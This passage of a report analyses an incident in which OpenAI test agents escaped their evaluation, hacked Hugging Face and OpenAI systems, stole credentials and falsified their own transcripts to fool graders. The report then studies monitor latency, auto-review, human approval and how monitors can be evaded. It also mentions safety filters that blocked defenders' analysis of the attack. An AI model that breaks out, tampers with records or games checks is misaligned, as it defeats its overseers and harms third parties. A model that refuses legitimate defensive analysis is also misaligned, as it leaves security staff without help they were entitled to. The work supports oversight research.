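The clean-up was also delayed. The agents had encoded much of what they stole, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets. Hugging Face staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines, and the company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It does not say how long the refusals delayed the work.

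### What outside researchers could check

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their investigation drew on messages and reasoning that only OpenAI held. Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", as though a single one had attacked it.

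Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had found the board and posted over a thousand messages. There were far fewer agents to stop on the first evening than on the afternoon of 11 July, when most of the agents then using the board were taking part in the attack. Stopping one agent at that point would have done little, since the others had its findings and stolen credentials.

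Wijk and colleagues also disagree with Hugging Face about the motive. Hugging Face believes the agents came to steal the test's solutions, but the researchers think they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could get around its checks. The agents had already found a way to work out the answers, but they believed the scorer would check their method. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI had never built that check.

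Some agents altered their own records because of the same mistaken belief. In about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, an agent succeeded in making it look as though it had run a different command, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. The two statements may be about different records. If they are about the same records, anyone relying on those transcripts would have missed some of what the agents did.

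Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their investigation was limited. They spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They did not cover the earlier incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or OpenAI's handling of the case. Their work therefore supports the figures for the agents' activity but not the account of who saw which alert and what they decided. The evidence for that account is OpenAI's own report. CrowdStrike, a security firm that OpenAI had engaged, could review the report's key findings.

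The researchers were also missing a small fraction of the agents' messages and activity. The roughly 1,300 transcripts they did have were too long for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication. The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They say they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, which influenced some of their drafting choices, but they stand by their conclusions.

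### The other systems the agents broke into

Hugging Face's servers were among several targets. OpenAI's report also describes agents using other people's accounts and twice taking control of OpenAI's own package store. The table gives the time from the first known misuse to the first sign that OpenAI's staff had noticed it.

| System | First known misuse | Time until OpenAI noticed | When the owner heard |
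|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face users' accounts, through leaked tokens | 13 May | No date given | No date given |
| OpenAI's package store, first takeover | 26 June, 20:15 | 4 to 28 hours | OpenAI is the owner. It reported the flaw to JFrog, the store's developer, on 6 July |
| An application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud service | 9 July, 08:30 | At least 10 days | No date given |
| A user's account at a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1 | 9 July, 18:59 | About 10 days | No date given |
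| Hugging Face's servers | 11 July, 04:38 | About 9 days | Hugging Face noticed by 13 July, and OpenAI told it on 20 July |
| OpenAI's package store, second takeover | 13 July, 08:46 | About 6 days | OpenAI is the owner |

The starting times in the table may be too late. According to noze's summary, Hugging Face's records show commands running on the Modal customer's system at 04:01 on 9 July, four and a half hours before the first command OpenAI lists. The table also leaves out break-ins that nobody has noticed, so its figures probably make detection look faster than it is.

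The Modal customer and the Organization 1 user seem to have suffered little damage. Modal says the agents never compromised its platform, and OpenAI found no wider effect on Organization 1. But the agents used both systems to store stolen material or launch attacks on others, and neither owner could cut off the agents' access without knowing about it. The same was true of the 14 Hugging Face users whose leaked tokens the agents found on 10 July and shared on the message board.

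Hugging Face had its own monitoring and security staff, so it did not have to wait for OpenAI's notice. The notice was mainly useful for explaining where the attack had come from. A smaller organisation would have depended on it much more.

On 13 July the agents stole the key that the package store used to sign its administrator credentials, and left copies of the stolen material in a part of the store that other agents could read. Six days later, in a separate evaluation, agents running on a different internal model found the copies and used them to make themselves administrators, taking over the store a second time. If OpenAI had noticed the theft on 13 July and replaced the key, the copies would have been useless.

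## Automated monitoring: how quickly it can raise an alert

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the company's own package store without setting off an alert. A record of an agent's actions helps only if a monitor reads it, rates it as abnormal and notifies someone. Each step adds to detection latency, and some failures look so much like ordinary work that the monitor never raises an alert.

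### From action to alert

After-the-fact monitoring checks actions an agent has already taken. The table lists the delays in monitoring the agent from the customer database example, which makes one call every five seconds and corrupts 10 records a second. The delays are assumptions, except the one for comparing scores, which comes from a formula explained below.

| Step | What happens | Delay |
|---|---|---:|
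| Write | The harness saves a record of the tool call | 1 second |
| Collect | A program gathers new records once a minute | Up to 60 seconds |
| Score | A model or a set of rules rates how suspicious each action is | 10 seconds |
| Compare | The monitor adds up the scores until the total passes a threshold | 2 minutes 12 seconds |
| Deliver | The alert reaches someone's phone | 5 seconds |

The alert arrives up to 3 minutes 28 seconds after the first bad change, and by then the agent has corrupted about 2,080 records. If the program gathered records only once a night, the wait for collection alone could be almost 24 hours. The agent would corrupt all 60,000 records within 100 minutes, so better scoring wouldn't help.

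The delay also depends on what the monitor collects each cycle. If it collects every action since the previous cycle, a one-minute cycle adds at most a minute. But if it takes a single reading per cycle, such as the current number of open connections, and needs 26 readings to raise an alert, the same cycle delays the alert by 26 minutes.

Nagaraj and Lee examine how to schedule several monitors. If ten monitors all take a reading at the same moment every ten minutes, the agent goes unobserved for ten minutes at a time. Spacing the readings evenly cuts the gap to one minute. The average time to detect a failure barely changes, because the same number of readings arrives per hour, but the worst case improves. An attacker who knew the schedule could still act between readings, so Nagaraj and Lee recommend shifting each reading by a small random amount, which keeps the gap under two minutes.

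They also advise recording the actions an agent attempts as well as those it completes. If a rate limit blocks most of an agent's deletions, a monitor that counts only completed deletions will record a nearly normal number, so the limit hides the evidence that something is wrong.

### Checking before or after the action

Auto-review in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, is one example of an inline check. Codex normally works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands without network access. It needs approval for anything else. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, a second agent can give this approval in place of the user, while the sandbox's limits stay the same. The reviewing agent considers the user's request, the security policy and the likely effect of the action, then approves or denies the action.

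*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

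Reviewing only the actions that leave the sandbox reduces the delay. At three seconds per review, reviewing all 10,000 actions would add more than eight hours, while reviewing the 720 that leave the sandbox would add 36 minutes. The three seconds are an assumption, since Trębacz and colleagues track the delay that auto-review adds but do not publish it.

They do report how often the reviewer denied actions that it should have denied:

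| Test | Share caught |
|---|---:|
| Overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection that tries to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
| Prompt injection, with destructive deletions and data tampering included | 90.2% |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench, where denying any action in the run counts as a catch | 96.1% |

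The overeager actions and injections were synthetic, because OpenAI's own traffic contains too few dangerous cases to test on. Adding deletions and tampering lowers the injection score by nine points. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the missed cases were not serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

A reviewer that catches 90% of bad calls helps less when a single call can delete a whole database, because about one bad call in ten would still get through. When an agent makes many small deletions, the reviewer has a new chance to catch each one. If its errors were independent, it would miss two in a row about 1% of the time, but it may well misjudge the same command the same way every time.

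The reviewer also never examines actions inside the sandbox. In Codex's normal mode, an agent could wipe its own project folder without approval, though it would need approval for a network request like the one that deleted PocketOS's database. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have tricked the reviewer into approving commands, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless.

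| | Inline check | After-the-fact monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest it can act | Before the harmful action | After the harmful action, plus the time to collect and score it |
| Cost in time | The agent waits for every check | The agent does not wait |
| Cost of a false alarm | A blocked action, which the agent can often work around | Someone's attention, or a needless stop |
| What it can prevent | Any action it blocks, including a single destructive call | Later actions in the same failure |
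| What it tends to miss | Harm that shows only across many actions, and actions nobody sends for review | Actions that leave no record |

An inline check can be much stricter than a monitor that pages people, because its false alarms are less disruptive. Even if all seven denials in the snapshot were mistakes, that would be one per 1,400 actions, or one every two hours for an agent that acts every five seconds. People wouldn't tolerate being paged that often, but a mistaken denial often just makes Codex try something else.

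An operator can use both kinds of check, but Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent itself.

### Why fewer false alarms mean later alerts

A single deletion rarely proves that an agent has gone wrong. A monitor that alerts on weak evidence will often be wrong, but waiting for more evidence delays the alert. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1950s as the problem of quickest change detection.

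The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The monitor keeps a running score that starts at zero and never falls below it. An action raises the score if it is more likely during a failure than during normal work, and lowers it if it is less likely. The change is the logarithm of the ratio of the first likelihood to the second. The monitor raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold.

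If the threshold is ln(A), the natural logarithm of A, false alarms come at least A observations apart on average. During a failure the score rises by an average of I per observation, where I measures how different bad behaviour looks from normal behaviour. The time to climb to the threshold is therefore roughly:

delay = ln(A) ÷ I observations

*Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) traces CUSUM to Page in 1954 and the use of worst-case average delay as a measure to Lorden in 1971. It credits Moustakides with proving in 1986 that no other rule with the same false-alarm rate as CUSUM has a shorter delay by that measure.

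Suppose an agent acts every 5 seconds, the operator accepts one false alarm a month, and I is 0.5. A is then 518,400, the number of actions the agent takes in a 30-day month, and ln(A) is about 13.2. The delay is about 26 actions, or 2 minutes 12 seconds.

If the operator runs 1,000 such agents and still wants only one false alarm a month in total, the alert threshold must be strict enough that each agent causes one only every 1,000 months on average. This raises the delay to about 40 actions, or 3 minutes 21 seconds. Without the stricter threshold, the operator would get 1,000 false alarms a month, about 33 a day.

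Cutting false alarms a thousandfold therefore delays the alert by only 14 actions. Accepting more false alarms likewise saves little time. Allowing one an hour instead of one a month, a 720-fold increase, would halve the delay for a single agent, saving 66 seconds.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The monitor knows how likely each action is in normal work and in a failure.
- The observations are independent of one another, which *Sequential analysis in a continuous spin-noise quantum sensor* (2025) states as a condition of the classic result.
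- The behaviour changes suddenly and stays changed.
- Every action reaches the monitor, and scoring it takes no time.

Real agents violate all of these assumptions to some degree. An agent's actions depend heavily on the ones before, and nobody has a full list of the ways it can fail. A failure that lasts only ten actions may end before the score reaches the threshold. The 26 actions are therefore a target for a well-informed monitor, and most real monitors will be slower.

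*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the theory to detecting when a language model starts to make something up. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best detector took 11 to 13 tokens and a simpler one took 31, not counting the cases they missed. If a monitor of agents' actions exceeded its theoretical minimum by the same factor as the best detector, the 26 actions would become 220 to 260, or about 20 minutes. This is a guess, since it extrapolates from a different task.

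Published tests of agent monitors report accuracy more often than delay. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) proposes a CUSUM alarm for networks of agents that adjusts its threshold to hold false alarms at a chosen rate. The paper argues that the delay in detecting a sustained rise in a monitored quantity grows at most in proportion to the threshold. This is a theoretical result, not a measurement on deployed agents.

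### When bad behaviour looks normal

The value of I has a much larger effect than the false-alarm rate. Suppose deletions make up 10% of an agent's normal actions, and the monitor only records whether each action is a deletion. If half of the actions are deletions during a failure, I is about 0.5:

I = 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 0.51

The table shows what happens when the failure is less obvious, with one false alarm a month as before.

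| Deletions during the failure | I | Delay for one agent | Delay for 1,000 agents sharing one false alarm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% of actions | 0.51 | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 20% | 0.044 | 25 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 11% | 0.0005 | 34 hours | 52 hours |
| 10% | 0 | Never, except by chance | Never, except by chance |

In the last row, the agent could be deleting entirely the wrong things. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a coding agent that switches from a scratch copy of the code to the main one while making destructive changes at its usual rate. A monitor that records only that rate can't detect the switch, and neither can more monitors of the same kind. The operator needs a monitor that records what each change affects.

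Monitors can also share a source of error. Five monitors that read the same log will all fail together if someone falsifies it. Even without an attacker, errors that they have in common do not average out. Nagaraj and Lee give the variance of the combined reading, compared with that of a single monitor, as:

r + (1 − r) ÷ N

Here N is the number of monitors and r is the correlation between their errors. With r at 0.5, five monitors reduce the variance to 0.6 times that of a single monitor. In the model, the delay shrinks in the same proportion, so 26 actions would become 16. Five independent monitors would cut the delay to about 5 actions, while 100 monitors with a correlation of 0.5 would cut it only to 13.

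If an attacker might control some of the monitors, the operator can use the median of their readings instead of the average. This works as long as fewer than half are compromised, but detection takes about 57% longer.

Operators can also set up signals that normal work hardly ever triggers. OpenAI says it is adding deception-based tripwires to its research systems. A typical tripwire is a fake password that no legitimate task would use. If normal agents touch it less than once in 518,400 actions, the monitor can raise an alert at the first touch and cause less than one false alarm a month per agent. The delay is then the time a misbehaving agent takes to find the password.

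### The race against the escape time

A fast alert is still too late if the agent crosses a dangerous limit first. Nagaraj and Lee turn this into a condition for agents whose risk builds up gradually:

detection latency + reaction time < escape time

Their reaction time runs from the decision to intervene until the intervention takes effect, so it is close to what this report calls stopping time. They assume the system decides automatically, without waiting for a person. The escape time is the distance to the limit divided by the speed at which the agent approaches it.

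The paper illustrates this with a trading agent whose borrowing is 2 units below its limit and rises by 0.1 units a second, so it reaches the limit in 20 seconds. A monitor that takes a reading every 0.1 seconds detects the problem in about 3.5 seconds, and the system needs another 0.05 seconds to react, which is soon enough to stop the agent before it reaches the limit. With a reading every 30 seconds, the formula gives a detection latency of about 17.5 minutes, and by then the agent has long since crossed the limit.

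The detection latency is the delay given by the change-detection result plus half the interval between readings, because a failure can start at any point between two readings. Nagaraj and Lee then derive the condition by adding the chances of crossing the limit through ordinary fluctuations, through a failure that the monitor hasn't yet detected, and through a sudden irreversible event. They model the undetected failure as a steady drift toward the limit plus random movement.

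This reasoning is sound as a rough guide, but satisfying the inequality does not guarantee safety. By their formula, the chance of having crossed the limit is already at least 50% when the total delay equals the escape time. They therefore require a margin, which must be larger the less risk the operator will tolerate.

The condition also uses the average detection latency, which can hide slow cases. A monitor that takes 5 seconds nine times out of ten and 60 seconds the tenth time has an average of 10.5 seconds. If the escape time is 20 seconds, the agent would still escape in about one failure out of ten, even though the average is well below 20 seconds. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the average works only if the delays cluster closely around it.

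They also overstate the condition by presenting it as necessary. If failures are rare enough, an operator can stay within a risk limit even when every failure escapes. For example, if one run in 10,000 fails and the limit is one escaped failure per 1,000 runs, the operator would meet the limit without a monitor.

A more practical problem is the false-alarm rate in the paper's examples. The coding agent has an escape time of 100 seconds, and its monitor takes a reading every second with a false-alarm level of 0.01. On the usual interpretation, that means a false alarm about every 100 seconds. The detection latency is then about 46 seconds, which meets the condition. If the operator allowed only one false alarm a day, the latency would rise to about 114 seconds and the agent would escape. The trading example has a similar false-alarm rate, but with one false alarm a day its detection latency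 would be about 7 seconds, still well under 20 seconds.

Nagaraj and Lee have no data from deployed agents. They call their parameters illustrative and describe fitting the model to real systems as an open problem. Their simulations closely matched the formula for crossing the limit, but the simulated detection delays differed from the predicted delays by about 14%. Because the simulations use the same model as the formulas, they can check the mathematics but can't show whether real agents drift in this way. The condition is most useful for ruling out designs, such as one that checks once an hour when the agent can reach its limit in a minute.

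### OpenAI's alert targets and its claim about July

After the July break-in, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Automated monitors examine this reasoning together with the agent's tool calls. OpenAI had previously used them mainly for its staff's coding agents and less for research runs like the one that went wrong. It now aims to monitor every internal use in which a model has access to tools.

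OpenAI aims for the system to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity "is surfaced". The most severe alerts page people at any hour, and OpenAI expects those people to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The time limit in the first target starts when the monitor flags the activity, not when the agent acts. If the monitor takes six hours to flag something, OpenAI could meet both targets and still leave the agent running for seven hours. If the monitor flags it immediately and staff use the full hour, an agent that acts every five seconds takes 720 more actions. The customer database agent would corrupt 36,000 of its 60,000 records in that hour.

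The second target changes what happens when people are unsure. If it had applied on 27 June, and OpenAI had rated that day's alert severe enough to page staff, they would have had to show that the alert was false before letting the run continue, and it was not false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents reached the internet more than three days before the first leak from Hugging Face's servers, so there was plenty of earlier activity to detect. OpenAI also says the models wrote very openly about their attempts to deceive the automated graders, which is the kind of reasoning a chain-of-thought monitor is built to detect.

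But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident in detail. It says it improved its ability to find this type of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight" for its reviews of past runs, but does not say how much of that work went into the monitor it now uses. A monitor adjusted to recognise one incident will do well on that incident but may do worse on the next.

The claim also doesn't include a false-alarm rate. A monitor that paged staff every day would also have paged them before the break-in, but by then they might have stopped taking it seriously. False alarms are a particular problem in a test of hacking skill, where normal work involves probing computers and writing attack code. Bad behaviour looks much like good behaviour, so I is small. OpenAI says its customer safeguards would have flagged the high-risk outputs from this test as unsafe. But those safeguards look for dangerous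 hacking in general, which the test requires, so they may not distinguish an agent doing its assigned task from one breaking out.

OpenAI also ran auto-review on records of some of the agents involved, and reports as a preliminary result that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. Like the monitoring claim, this result is weakened by OpenAI's choice of records in which it already knew something had gone wrong. A fairer test would run both systems on a mix of ordinary and harmful runs that their builders had not studied, and count false alarms as well as correct alerts.

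### How long other intrusions go unnoticed

Security firms publish figures on how long intruders stay in a network before anyone notices. The latest are in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. Mandiant sells incident response and security advice. Its cases are ones where an organisation called in outside investigators, so they are not a random sample of intrusions.

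| Measure | Earlier figure | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median time unnoticed, all intrusions | 11 days | 14 days |
| Median for espionage, and for North Korean workers hired under false identities | Not given | 122 days |
| Share of cases that the organisation detected itself first | 43% | 52% |
| Median time from a break-in to handing the access to another criminal group | More than 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds |

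Mandiant attributes the longer median mainly to intruders who hide in devices at the edge of a network, which often lack standard monitoring. Their actions there leave no record for a monitor to check. Kutscher adds that some intruders stay for nearly 400 days while many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so a later investigation can't establish how they got in.

These figures describe human attackers. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. OpenAI took eleven and a half days to detect the July escape, close to the 14-day median, but an agent can do far more in that time than most people could. At one action every five seconds, an agent could take about 242,000 actions in 14 days.

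The 22-second figure affects how monitors should treat minor alerts. Criminal groups that specialise in breaking into systems now often install the next group's tools during the initial infection. A routine malware warning may therefore be the only notice before a much more damaging attack, and Kutscher advises security teams to give such warnings high priority. Following that advice means investigating many more alerts that turn out to be harmless.

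## Human review: how long people take to look and decide

People review agents at two points. Someone may have to approve an action while the agent waits to take it. After an alert, someone has to work out what the agent has already done and decide whether to stop it, usually while it keeps running. A slow approval mostly delays the work, but a slow response to an alert adds to the decision time and so to the damage.

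### What a reviewer has to understand

To approve an action, a reviewer needs to know what the user allowed, what exactly the agent is about to do, and how earlier steps affect it. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Planted instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so only someone who knows about the copying step can tell that the request is wrong.

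Seeing the full command may not help either. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of how agents damage files.

To judge an alert, a reviewer has to read more to establish what happened, whether it did harm and what the agent can still reach. A reviewer who gets the facts right may still make the wrong decision, as when OpenAI's staff traced the 27 June alert to its source and let the run continue.

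Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, timed twelve employees of a large technology company as they checked finished runs. The participants read an agent's record of its steps, with screenshots, and decided whether its answer to a question was right. Half of the answers were wrong. With the standard display, participants took 233 seconds on average and judged 73% of the answers correctly. They might have taken longer without the soft limit of five minutes.

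These records are slow to read because they list every step, often repetitively, and the error may be one detail on one screenshot. In an earlier study by the same team, an agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six of 12 attempts, it could not find the youth price and estimated one, and only three of the six users noticed. A summary is quicker to read but can leave out the faulty step. The team's redesigned display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, cut the average time only to 221 seconds. According to the published figures, people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and they were more confident in those mistakes with the new one.

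### How a queue builds up

Suppose a reviewer can clear 30 alerts an hour, at an average of two minutes each, and 24 an hour arrive at random. The reviewer is free a fifth of the time, but alerts sometimes arrive together and some take longer than two minutes, so a queue forms. The average time from an alert's arrival to a decision is:

average time in hours = 1 ÷ (alerts cleared per hour − alerts arriving per hour)

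Here that is a sixth of an hour, or 10 minutes, including eight minutes of waiting before review. The last column of the table shows how many records the customer database agent would corrupt in that time, at 10 a second.

| Alerts arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Records corrupted in that time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | 2,400 |
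| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 6,000 |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 12,000 |
| 29 | 97% | 1 hour | 36,000 |
| 30 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Eventually all 60,000 |

When a reviewer's load rises from 24 alerts an hour to 29, the average decision takes six times as long. This matters when an operator sets a monitor's threshold. In the earlier example, accepting 720 times as many false alarms made detection about a minute faster. If those extra false alarms raised the reviewer's load from 24 alerts an hour to 29, the average decision would take 50 minutes longer.

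The formula assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times vary widely, and that one reviewer handles alerts in order. If every review took exactly two minutes, the average would fall to 6 minutes at 24 alerts an hour and 31 minutes at 29. Bursts of alerts lengthen the wait, and one failing agent can easily cause a burst. The formula also gives a long-run average, which the queue takes days to reach at 29 alerts an hour, so a reviewer who starts a shift with no backlog would get to alerts sooner than the table suggests.

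Urgent alerts get a decision much sooner when reviewers take them first. If two of the 29 hourly alerts are urgent, those two each get a decision in about four minutes on average. But this works only if the monitor rates alerts correctly. By one account, Hugging Face lost time in July because its system had not rated the alert critical.

An agent that acts every five seconds takes 720 actions an hour. If each action takes two minutes to review, 24 people working without a break could not quite keep up, because they would have no spare time to clear the backlogs caused by random variation. Even if a monitor flagged only one action in 30, the agent would still take up 80% of one reviewer's time. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among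 the failures to plan for.

Approval requests queue differently because an agent that is waiting for an answer can't send another request, so the queue never holds more requests than there are agents. Instead, the agents sit idle while they wait. If each approval takes 33 seconds, an agent that would otherwise take 720 actions an hour takes about 95. Ten such agents sharing one reviewer would each take about 11 an hour.

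### Alert fatigue in security teams

Security teams have had this problem for decades. According to *Cutting the Fuse* (2025), a large company's security centre may receive over 17,000 alerts a week, and analysts consider more than half of them false. If each analyst reviewed 30 alerts an hour, the company would need at least four on duty at all times to keep up with about 100 an hour, day and night. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) reports that many teams leave a substantial share of alerts uninvestigated.

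Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when real failures are rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Axelsson with working this out for computer intrusions. Suppose agents take 10,000 harmless actions for every harmful one, and a monitor catches every harmful action but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The reviewer gets 100 false alarms for each real one, and after a few hours of dismissing them, may dismiss the real one too. The same survey measures fatigue partly by how far an analyst's accuracy falls during a shift.

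These papers propose tools for sorting alerts and mostly repeat workload figures from other sources, so the figures give only a rough idea of scale.

### How carefully people read approval prompts

By default, Claude Code long asked for approval before every command and file change. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve most of them. To test how carefully people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers denied it 13.6% of the time overall, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

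Two smaller studies found that people denied far more bad actions. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful, with 20 people using each of four displays. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

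| Study and display | Bad actions among those shown | Time per decision | Bad actions denied |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompt | One per session | Not given | 13.6% |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 | About 8 seconds (mean) | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 16 seconds (median) | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, exact action | 6 of 12 | 23 seconds (median) | 56.7% |
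| Hossain and colleagues, exact action, user's instructions and full log | 6 of 12 | 39 seconds (median) | 67.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, same facts with a summary of the consequence | 6 of 12 | 33 seconds (median) | 75.8% |

The studies' results probably differ partly because harmful actions were rarer in Anthropic's. People who see a harmful request every other time stay suspicious, while Anthropic's testers might click through dozens of harmless prompts before the dangerous one. Dangerous commands are rare in real work too, so Anthropic's study is more realistic in that respect. But its testers had none of their own files at stake, so they had less reason to be careful than someone working on a real project. Anthropic was also comparing manual approval with a product it wanted to make the default.

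The bad actions in Yan's study were milder, and some participants may have been happy to allow them. When participants had to approve every action, 30 of 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to.

In the Hossain study, people who saw the full log took more than twice as long to decide as those who saw only the short description, and they denied about 50% more of the harmful requests. People who saw the consequence summary decided faster than those who saw the log and approved slightly fewer harmful requests, though that difference could be due to chance. They also denied 14% of legitimate requests, compared with 8% for people who saw only the short description.

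Programmers who check an agent's finished work miss many faults as well. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden fault. The code passed the checks provided, although the instructions warned that these covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they failed. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking finds more faults. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

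An obvious failure made participants more alert, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden fault. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but the results suggest that a reviewer's caution after an incident may wear off quickly.

### What changes with experience

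As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt the agent more often. Blockchain News reports figures from an Anthropic study published in February 2026:

- New users let the agent run without approval prompts in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%.
- New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%.

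A turn in this study runs from the user's message until the agent stops. According to jc-aiwiki, the median turn lasted 45 seconds, and the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes the two trends as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. But The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's text, notes that some of the change may just be users adjusting a default they never wanted. Users who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the product enough to keep using it.

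The interruption rates also don't show whether anyone stepped in soon enough to prevent harm.

### The case for approval and the case against it

Approval comes before the action, so unlike a later alert, it can prevent a loss that takes only one call. In the earlier example, an agent deleted a production database of 60,000 records in one task out of 1,000, for an expected loss of 60 records per task. A reviewer who denied 75.8% of such calls would cut this to about 15, while one who denied 13.6%, the rate in Anthropic's study, would cut it only to about 52. A token limited to staging cut it to 2 without human review.

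The benefit of requiring approval also depends on what the approval prompt contains. If PocketOS's agent had needed approval, someone could have stopped the deletion. But if the prompt had named only the volume, the reviewer would not have learned from it that the volume held the live data and the backups, and might have assumed, as the agent apparently did, that only staging was at risk.

The drop from 17% to 5% suggests that habit weakens approval. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 agent users reported reading approval prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that users have to supervise the agent while doing their own work. People are also more likely to agree with a decision if they see it before forming their own view, and an approval prompt always presents the agent's choice first.

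Waiting for human review also delays the work. If an agent asks for permission at 6:05 p.m. and the user doesn't look until 9 a.m. the next day, the work stops for almost 15 hours. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that people can't start a large task and walk away when the agent keeps asking for permission, so some developers switch the prompts off. As of June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that automatic approval played a part in 80 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. The reports exclude sessions where nothing went wrong, so this figure doesn't show how risky automatic approval is.

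Anthropic has since made review by a second model the default for most individual users and small teams. Part of its evidence comes from real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. This doesn't prove that manual approval is more dangerous, because the comparison covers only flagged sessions and people may choose manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

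### Asking only about the actions that matter

A common proposal is to ask people only about irreversible or costly actions. If that were one action in 100, an agent acting every five seconds would produce about seven prompts an hour. At 33 seconds each, these would take a person about four minutes. Prompts from ten agents would take about 40 minutes of every hour, which one person could manage but would probably find unpleasant.

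Ordinary work may need few approval prompts. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested approval designs on 97 harmless tasks, which needed an average of 0.75 prompts each and were never blocked by mistake. The approvers were simulated, so the test didn't measure how carefully people would read the prompts.

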